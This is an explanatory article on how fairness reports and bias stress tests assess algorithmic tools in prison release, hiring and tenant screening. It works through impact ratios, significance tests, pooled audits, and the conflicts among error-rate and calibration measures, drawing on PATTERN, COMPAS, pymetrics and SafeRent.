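# Fairness reports and bias stress tests for AI used in criminal justice, employment and housing

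## The decisions, the tools and the two kinds of test

A fairness report is a recurring document that gives a decision system's results separately for each group of people, using a stated method and covering a stated period. A bias stress test changes the system's inputs, population or operating conditions to see whether gaps between groups' results appear or grow. Both are used to check software that helps decide who leaves prison early, who gets a job interview and who may rent an apartment. The groups are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination.

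### Three tools

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores the people in its custody with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Congress ordered a tool of this kind in the First Step Act of 2018. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reprints the scoring guide, which has fifteen items, including age, criminal history, past violence, education, drug treatment, misconduct in prison and courses completed. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the total puts a person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Men and women each have two separate scales, one that predicts any rearrest (most traffic offences aside) or return to federal custody within three years, and another that predicts rearrest for violence.

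A 28-year-old man with a high-school diploma, no recorded drug problem, no violence on his record and no misconduct in prison, but 11 criminal history points, would score 52 on the general scale, which is medium risk (40 to 54). He would get 28 points for his age and 32 for his criminal history, less 2 for the diploma and 6 because he needs no drug treatment. When he turns 30, his age would count for only 21 points, and finishing two courses would take off another 6. His score would then be 39, the highest that counts as low risk.

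That one point can affect how soon a prisoner leaves prison. At each reassessment, staff press a button and software works out the new risk level from the prison record system, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a review by the audit office of Congress. For every 30 days, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards supervised release or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before their credits count.

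In hiring, the software company Workday offers employers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the employer's job posting and from the applicant's CV or application form, compares the two lists and reports the match as strong, good, fair, low, pending or impossible to score. The employer can switch the feature off or ignore the result. How much of the decision the software makes is disputed. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, sued the company for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that reply hard to reconcile with Workday's own description of the feature, and noted that software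 can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone by itself. The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. HR Dive reported that a later order extended the group to people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a different set of Workday features. The court ruled again in June 2026, on Workday's motion to dismiss the case, but the law firm Duane Morris pointed out that this decision also left the merits open, and it is still unproven whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

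SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 for each prospective tenant. The company's *Predictive Scoring Model* lists rental debt, sub-prime credit, eviction history and the applicant's credit report among the inputs. The score predicts the landlord's losses from unpaid rent, broken leases and damage. The landlord formally decides, but with little information. According to a government court filing quoted by the trade association CDIA, the landlord receives the score with "approve" or "deny" wording and does not see what information the algorithm used. The landlord also cannot adjust the score, according to the complaint as summarised by Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs.

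That complaint came from Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black applicants who pay part of their rent with housing vouchers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, they alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and unrelated debts while leaving out the vouchers. The omission seems odd because, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* explains, a public agency pays most of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. SafeRent settled in November 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so the allegations never went to trial.

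Better data would have been hard to find. The federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2022), cited a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22 percent of state cases were ambiguous or false. It also cited industry estimates that the credit reporting system holds rent payment history for only about 2 percent of renters. A tenant score relies on old debts and court filings partly because the most relevant fact, whether the applicant has paid rent before, is almost never on file.

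PATTERN and the SafeRent Score each do one job. General language models now do some of the same work but have no fixed purpose. An employer can ask a chatbot to rank a pile of CVs against a job posting, and the next customer may use the same model to summarise contracts. This makes fairness harder to define. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from the broad agreement among researchers that fairness depends on context, which a general-purpose model lacks until somebody puts it to use. They want the company that provides the model to disclose whom it serves, and the company that deploys it to evaluate what happens where it is used, but they don't prescribe any particular outcome.

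### Two ways to discriminate

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of a protected trait, whether through an open rule or a hidden intention. A hiring program that deducted points from applicants for being over 50 would be a clear example.

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The claims against SafeRent and Workday both rest on it. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (2022) lists the three issues a court considers in such a claim: whether the practice disproportionately harms the group, whether the business has a justification for it, and whether a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same result. For hiring, US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule,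 under which one group's selection rate should not fall below 80 percent of another's. British law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. How far disparate impact law should reach is now contested in the United States.

A line of code or an email can reveal disparate treatment, but detecting disparate impact requires statistics by group because no single applicant's file can show it. Mary Louis could see her own rejection, but she would have needed thousands of scores, and some way of telling which group each applicant belonged to, to see whether there was a pattern.

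### What counts as a fairness report or a stress test

Of the three tools, PATTERN comes closest to having a true fairness report. The National Institute of Justice document is the fourth of the annual reports that the First Step Act required. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, gives results for five racial and ethnic groups, and repeats the previous edition's analyses so that readers can compare one year with another. Private companies seldom publish such reports. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* proposes that they should, using sustainability reports as a model. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a company would either disclose which fairness measures it uses and the results, or publicly explain why it does not.

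A fairness report describes the past. In this one, the researchers calculated PATTERN scores afterwards from old records, because the tool came into use in January 2020, after everyone in the 2019 group had left prison. The report therefore measures how the tool would have rated people it never affected. The researchers also warned that results for the next group would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed whom the police arrested. In a stress test, researchers would simulate such a change using existing records. They could raise the arrest rate in some neighbourhoods by a third, for example, and measure how much the gaps between groups changed.

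Other stress tests change details about the applicant while keeping outside conditions the same. A tester could give Candidate Skills Match the same CV twice, with graduation dates twenty years apart, or send SafeRent two files that are identical except that only one mentions a housing voucher. If the lawsuit described the SafeRent score correctly, both files would get the same score, which would be a fault because the score should take the voucher into account.

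Several better-known exercises resemble these two but don't serve the same purpose. One is the impact assessment, which an organisation normally writes before it switches a system on, to forecast what could go wrong. European data protection law requires one for high-risk processing of personal data, including large-scale profiling. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* objects that the law leaves the method to the organisation and that the official guidance mentions no measure of fairness. The organisation also doesn't have to publish the result, and it can meet the requirement in full without producing any figures broken down by group.

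An accuracy validation tests whether people with high scores reoffend, or default, more often than people with low scores. PATTERN does respectably on this test. Its AUC, a standard measure of ranking, runs from 0.745 to 0.776 across the scales and follow-up periods. This means that in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the one who reoffended had the higher score about three times in four. But the AUC can be high even when the same score means different things for different groups, and the National Institute of Justice found this with PATTERN. On the general scales, Black, Hispanic and Asian people had lower rates of recorded reoffending than white people with equal scores, so the tool overstates their risk.

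A laboratory benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers run on many models to compare them. It is cheap to run and repeatable, and for general-purpose models it is often the only evidence available. Its weakness is that the test cases differ from the setting where the model is used, so a model with an excellent score may still rank the applicants of a particular warehouse unfairly. Raman and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks can miss the real risks when someone puts a general-purpose model to a new use, because much of the harm depends on how an office acts on the output. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, tells organisations to assess whether measurements from one context hold in another.

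### What banks lend to the idea

The phrase "stress test" was used in banking before it was used in this field. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators calculated what the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose if the recession turned out worse than forecasters expected. Ten of them needed more capital and had to raise about $75 billion in total. Congress made such tests a standing requirement in 2010.

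Suppose a bank has $12 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, for every $100 of assets weighted by risk. The regulator sets a scenario, such as 10 percent unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices, and calculates that the bank would lose $5. That would leave $7, which is above the $4.50 minimum, whereas a $9 loss would leave only $3. Under the current US version of the test, a bank with a larger projected loss must hold more capital, and a bank that holds too little faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

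Three features of bank stress tests are worth borrowing. The scenario is severe but plausible, so passing shows that a bank can withstand more than favourable conditions. The regulator sets the pass mark before anyone sees the result, and a bank that fails faces consequences. Guidance on AI has begun to recommend a similar approach, at least on paper. NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits for a system and plan how to correct it when results go beyond them. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* has separate parts on setting thresholds and on what to do when a system exceeds them.

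PATTERN shows that annual measurement can make a problem public without solving it when there is no pass mark or penalty. The First Step Act directs the Justice Department to see that disparities are "reduced to the greatest extent possible", a standard with no numerical limit or penalty. The department moved the cut-offs between risk levels in 2022, which reduced the racial impact. But GAO found that the overprediction persisted and, for Black men and women, was worse than in earlier reports.

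Bias stress tests differ from bank stress tests because fairness has no common unit. Banks measure capital in dollars, so a loss on mortgages and a profit on credit cards add up to one figure that everyone accepts as the one that matters, and a bank that is short can raise more. GAO reports that PATTERN's general scale for men overpredicts reoffending by more than 6 percent for Black men and underpredicts it by nearly 13 percent for Native American men, relative to white men. Nobody would let one error offset the other and call the sum fair. The National Institute of Justice concedes that even for a single pair of groups, definitions of fairness conflict and no tool can satisfy them all. A regulator can still set a pass mark for a bias stress test, but has to choose a measure first, and that choice is a judgement about which harm matters most.

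Banks also have a stronger motive than landlords to act on a bad test result, because a bank that ignores one may fail. A landlord whose screening software wrongly turns away applicants with vouchers will usually fill the apartment with someone else, and the harm falls on the rejected applicants, who never see their scores.

Anyone who designs or reads one of these tests has to decide what to measure, because a system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. They also have to decide which conditions to test under, because last year's applicants or policing may be a poor guide to next year's. The hardest question is what a pass proves if the records used in the test already reflect the unequal treatment it is supposed to detect.

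## Comparing how often each group is selected

The simplest thing to measure is how often a system accepts people from each group. An employer can calculate this from only each applicant's group and result, without knowing how the software works. US regulators have used this method since the 1970s, and New York City chose it for its law on hiring software.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

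A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer or its software selects. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule comes from the hiring guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978). Under these guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates that disadvantages a group. The guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department has concluded that they violate the Constitution, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

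In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, an employer hires 60 percent of its white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate falls below the four-fifths threshold.

The agencies call this a rule of thumb because the ratio can mislead in both directions. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and that excludes 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact because the percentages come from large national samples. The ratio is a weak test when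 an employer accepts nearly everyone, because a group with a selection rate of 80 percent or more can't fail it when no other group's rate can exceed 100 percent.

Small numbers cause the opposite mistake. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20 and 15 percent, and their ratio of 0.75 fails the test. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher than the white rate.

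A two-sample z-test shows how easily chance could produce a gap. It divides the difference between two selection rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant. Two groups with the same underlying chance of selection would differ by that much, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. For the employer with 100 applicants, p is 0.19 and z is about 0.5, so the gap is weak evidence that the groups' underlying chances differ. With 100 times as many applicants and the same hiring rates, the ratio would still be 0.75 but z would be about 5.

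Significance alone would be a poor rule too. An employer that hires 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.5 and a z of only 1.3. A small firm could hire at these rates for years without any single round reaching 1.96. The EEOC therefore relies mainly on the ratio. Where numbers are small, it can look at results over a longer period or from similar use of the same test elsewhere.

### What New York City requires

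Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculation for this test.

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for every category of applicant. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scored above the median for the whole sample. Either way, the auditor calculates the figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own ratio. The categories come from the EEO-1, an annual federal report on company workforces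 that the EEOC now plans to eliminate, according to the law firm Ogletree. The published summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The rule's example of this is a CV-screening tool that several employers use. It selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, a ratio of 0.98, and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84. Of the fourteen combined categories, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets the auditor omit this ratio because the category makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If the auditor does so, the summary must include a justification, along with the category's size and selection rate.

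Because the limit is a share of the data, even a very small group can exceed it when the sample is small. The rule's other example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the combined categories contain only four people each, but the auditor has to include both because four is 2.4 percent of 168.

Ten of the fourteen combined categories in this example have ratios below 0.8, and it is hard to tell which gaps matter. The racial categories, which are larger, show why. Hispanic applicants have the highest scoring rate, with 18 of 28 above the median. White applicants, with 15 of 40, have a ratio of 0.58 and a z of 2.2. Black applicants, with 16 of 32, have a ratio of 0.78 but a z of only 1.1, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rule doesn't require the z-test that would distinguish these two cases. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's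 answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirm that the city has set no standard for statistical significance. The city has set no minimum ratio either.

The combined categories go further than federal practice. The EEOC compares men with women and racial groups with one another, but doesn't require employers to compare, say, Black women with white men. It reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though this can still happen. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women, both sexes and both races have a selection rate of 40 percent, but white women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.6.

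The scoring rate has a different weakness, because the employer may not use the median as its cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics, whose software recommends job applicants to employers, allowed for this by testing each model at two cut-offs before release. The company usually marked people as "recommended" from the 50th percentile and "highly recommended" from the 70th.

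### One ratio for many jobs

An auditor in New York may combine records from several employers, and the city's answers add that those employers need not have hired for the same type of position. This matters because a pooled ratio can pass when every job in the pool fails. Suppose one vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
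|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.60 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 580 of 1,200 (48%) | 0.88 for Black applicants |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and each gap has a z-score above 5. The pooled ratio passes because the software selects Black applicants at a lower rate for job A and white applicants at a lower rate for job B, so the two gaps offset each other. The passing ratio does not help the applicants disadvantaged in either job.

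Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose job C accepts 60 percent of applicants and job D accepts 20 percent, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose job C, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose job D, and the rest choose the other job, the pooled selection rates are 52 percent for white applicants and 28 percent for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

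Federal guidance avoids both errors because it calls for assessing adverse impact separately for each job. The assessment starts with the whole hiring process, from application to offer, and normally extends to a single step, such as a software screen, only if the whole process has an adverse impact.

Pooling is still useful because many jobs attract too few applicants from some groups for any test to work, and an employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own. Running separate tests also makes a false alarm more likely. But an applicant deals with one employer and one job, and a pooled ratio only describes the vendor's software in general. Where a job has enough applicants for a separate test, it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

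### Four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice matters in practice. pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no right to veto the research.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the employees. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat everyone else as rejected. They couldn't see the employers' final decisions, but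 the assumption is reasonable because recruiters could hardly have read all of the roughly 2,400 applications that the average position drew.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the software passed. It recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90.

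They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough data on race, and 136 of them (17.6 percent) met both conditions. Some of these could be flukes, because 772 tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, would produce about 39 significant differences even if no real ones existed.

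The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5 percent. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Each rank has its own limit. With 772 tests, the limit for the hundredth smallest p-value is 100/772 of 0.05, or about 0.0065. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. After this correction, 82 positions, or 10.6 percent of those tested, still showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

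These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. The researchers found adverse impact against Asian applicants at 5.3 percent of the positions tested, which received 14.7 percent of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

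*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), gives the 26 percent as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The summary also claims that the tools increase racial bias, which the study can't establish because it has no data on how the same employers would have chosen without the software.

The pooled and separate results probably differ mostly because hundreds of positions with small gaps or none diluted the 82 with large ones. Gaps in opposite directions, as in jobs A and B, seem to explain little of the difference, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the failures. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions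 tested had adverse impact.

Combining race with sex raised the figures. Black women sent 43.8 percent of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since the highest rate among many small groups tends to exceed the highest rate among a few large ones.

The biggest gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. Nobody knows how the software treated Black applicants at the 974 positions with too little data to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect they have undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of positions and people affected, but complete data could raise or lower the percentage of positions affected. An auditor in New York would face the same problem, because the city does not allow auditors to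 infer an applicant's race.

pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported an average ratio of 0.93 between Black and white applicants, in a study of about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs. The newer pooled figures broadly agree with theirs. The company's researchers had in fact calculated a ratio for each job before averaging, and the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. A ratio of 0.8 was therefore only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, and some of the jobs probably fell below it. They also compared the software with conventional aptitude tests, which tend to produce wider gaps between groups, a comparison that the newer study does not make.

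The company had also tried to prevent adverse impact. In an audit that pymetrics paid for, Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the company's code applied the four-fifths rule to each model before release. They tried to get a biased model past the checks and failed. A model that passed could still fail later, because the check used people from pymetrics' database, with equal shares from each protected group, and applicants for a particular job may play the games differently. The auditors did not examine the company's tests of models already in use.

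Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors test each position separately. They point out that New York's guidance does not distinguish between positions, and that the underlying law has had limited effect because employers can judge for themselves whether it covers them.

### The same person, rejected everywhere

Group selection rates also don't show a harm that falls on individuals. When many employers use the same vendor, one person may be rejected by all of them, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4 percent received none, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

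If every position had rejected 42 percent of its applicants independently, someone who applied to four would have been rejected from all of them only about 3 percent of the time. The researchers repeated this calculation with each position's actual rejection rate and found that systemic rejection was more common than expected by chance for every number of applications. Part of the reason is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, so if one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, the applicant would get the same score at any other company that used it.

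The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently, and the researchers suggest that the shared vendor may explain the difference. The economists made their invented CVs equally appealing, which weakens the comparison, because real applicants differ in ability and employers with nothing in common may all turn down a weak candidate. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

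A simulation partly addresses this objection. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But people rarely apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited each person to models that had also screened applicants from that person's field of search, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

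### What selection rates leave out

An impact ratio does not measure qualifications. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a job can do it well, and the employer selects 40 of each. The ratio is a perfect 1, but even if the employer selects every capable woman, it rejects at least half of the capable men. An employer that selected exactly the people who could do the job would have a ratio of 0.5 and would fail. The law accepts this limitation because a low ratio only opens the inquiry, and the employer may still justify its method.

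The ratio also depends on who applies. If an employer's reputation puts off all but the strongest Black candidates, those who do apply may have a high selection rate, and the people who stayed away will not appear in the figures. Conversely, a recruitment campaign that attracts many inexperienced women may lower women's selection rate without any change in how the employer judges them. The EEOC guidelines allow for both situations, but an auditor with only a table of applicants and results will not notice either. The federal calculation also excludes people who withdraw partway, which could matter for a test that many applicants abandon. New York's law does not cover software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, even though such software affects who applies.

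Selection rates also cannot show whether a tool predicts job performance. An employer that chose applicants at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1 but learn nothing about who could do the work. The federal guidelines require evidence that a test is valid for the job only when it has an adverse impact, and New York's audit doesn't require such evidence. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Bommasani and colleagues tested whether pymetrics' games predict performance, so a model with an impact ratio of 0.7 might be selecting better workers or rejecting people for irrelevant habits of play. To find out, an employer would have to compare the model's recommendations with later job performance, which it cannot observe for the people it rejected.

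## Comparing how often a risk score is wrong for each group

A prediction of rearrest is easier to check than a hiring decision, because most people with a risk score return to the community and police records later show who was arrested again. Those records are a flawed measure of crime, but reviewers can use them to count a tool's mistakes in each group.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk, and two years later a reviewer looks up who has a new arrest. There are 100 defendants in each group:

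| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 20 | 12 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 20 | 12 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 30 | 58 |

The base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest, is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged. It is 20 of 50 in group A, or 40 percent, and 12 of 70 in group B, or 17 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag. It is 40 percent in both groups. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. It is 30 of 50 in group A and 18 of 30 in group B, or 60 percent in both.

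Calibration means that people with the same score have the same recorded outcome rate, whatever their group. This tool has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Flagged people had the same rate of new arrests in both groups, but among unflagged people, 40 percent of group A had a new arrest, compared with 17 percent of group B. The tool therefore has equal positive predictive values but is not calibrated, and an auditor who checked only the flagged people would miss the difference.

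### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in a Florida suburb, then dropped them when a woman ran after them. The police charged both with burglary and petty theft of items worth $80. *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), reported that a commercial risk score called COMPAS rated Borden high risk. She had no new charges over the next two years, so the rating was a false positive.

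Angwin and colleagues then checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, counting medium and high scores as flags. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had flagged 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had not flagged 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants. They concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

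Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the reporters had used the wrong measure. A judge sees the score but doesn't know the outcome, so the company compared people with the same rating. Among those flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. By this measure the tool treated the groups about equally, and a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

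Both calculations were correct and used the same records. Predictive value is the natural measure for a judge deciding what a high score means. The false positive rate matters more to someone like Borden, who will stay out of trouble and wants to know the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. The two calculations could lead to different conclusions because the groups had different base rates. About 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were arrested again.

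### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out the exact relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN people with a new arrest, and the tool flags a share of them equal to 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR). For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these together gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

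FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When the predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4, the last two factors multiply to 0.4. Group A in the table has a base rate of 50 percent, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 40 percent. Group B has a base rate of 30 percent, so p/(1 − p) is 0.43 and the false positive rate is 17 percent. The tool's designers could not have changed either false positive rate without also changing the predictive value or the false negative rate.

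If the designer requires group B to have the same error rates as group A, the tool must flag 18 of the 30 people in group B who have a new arrest and 28 of the 70 who don't. Then 39 percent of flagged people in group B would have a new arrest, compared with 60 percent in group A. A judge who read the flag the same way for everyone would be too harsh on group B.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if a flag is never wrong. It is small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 50 and 48 percent, the same formula gives false positive rates of 40 and 37 percent.

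Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 have the predicted outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
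- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If y is the average score of people with the outcome and x is the average for people without it, then py + (1 − p)x = p, and so:

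x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 0.6 in both groups, x is 0.40 at a base rate of 50 percent and 0.17 at 30 percent. The two groups can have the same x only if their base rates match, or if y is 1 and x is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the problem.

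### One threshold, unequal error rates

A tool can have different error rates for different groups even when it is calibrated and applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a tool gives each person a risk of either 60 or 20 percent, both figures are accurate in every group, and the tool flags anyone above 50 percent. In group C, 60 people have the higher score and 40 have the lower one. In group D, 20 have the higher score and 80 have the lower one.

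In group C, 24 of the 60 flagged people and 32 of the 40 unflagged people will have no new arrest. The false positive rate is therefore 24 of 56, or 43 percent. In group D it is 8 of 72, or 11 percent. Group C's rate is nearly four times group D's, although two people with the same risk always get the same treatment. The rates differ because more of group C's members have scores above the threshold.

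A group's false positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. If the police started arresting low-risk members of group C for minor offences, the tool might score another 100 people at 20 percent risk. Eighty of them would not be arrested again, so the group's false positive rate would fall from 43 to 18 percent, but the same 24 people would still be wrongly flagged.

For reasons like these, some researchers distrust the measure. The National Institute of Justice cites Sharad Goel and colleagues, who argue that a gap in false positive rates often reflects differences between the populations more than bias in the tool. That is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of a biased score, but the gap can still do harm. Three times as many people in group C as in group D suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction, and they may reasonably object to how severe those consequences are.

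Calibration also has a weakness, because a tool can pass a calibration test while leaving out useful information about one group and doing that group serious harm. Suppose the tool's owner replaces the individual scores in group C with the group average of 44 percent. The scores are still calibrated, because 44 percent of the people with that score will have a new arrest. But if the threshold is 40 percent, the tool flags all 100 people, including the 40 it had previously identified as low risk.

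Readers comparing error rates by group also need each group's base rate and the outcome rate at each score. They can then use Chouldechova's formula to calculate how large a gap in error rates the base rates alone would produce.

### PATTERN's results by race

PATTERN, the federal prison risk score, has had the longest-running public review of this kind. The First Step Act, as quoted in the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), requires each annual review to validate the tool statistically and compare reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners" in different demographic groups. This comparison is in effect a calibration test. The provision on disparities does not mention error rates, but the reviewers have published them too.

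Developers set the current version's weights using 150,592 people released from 2009 to 2013 and checked them on 74,375 people released in the next two years, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). All years are federal fiscal years, which start in October. Reviewers have since tested the tool on the people released in each year from 2016 to 2019, about 38,000 to 42,000 a year.

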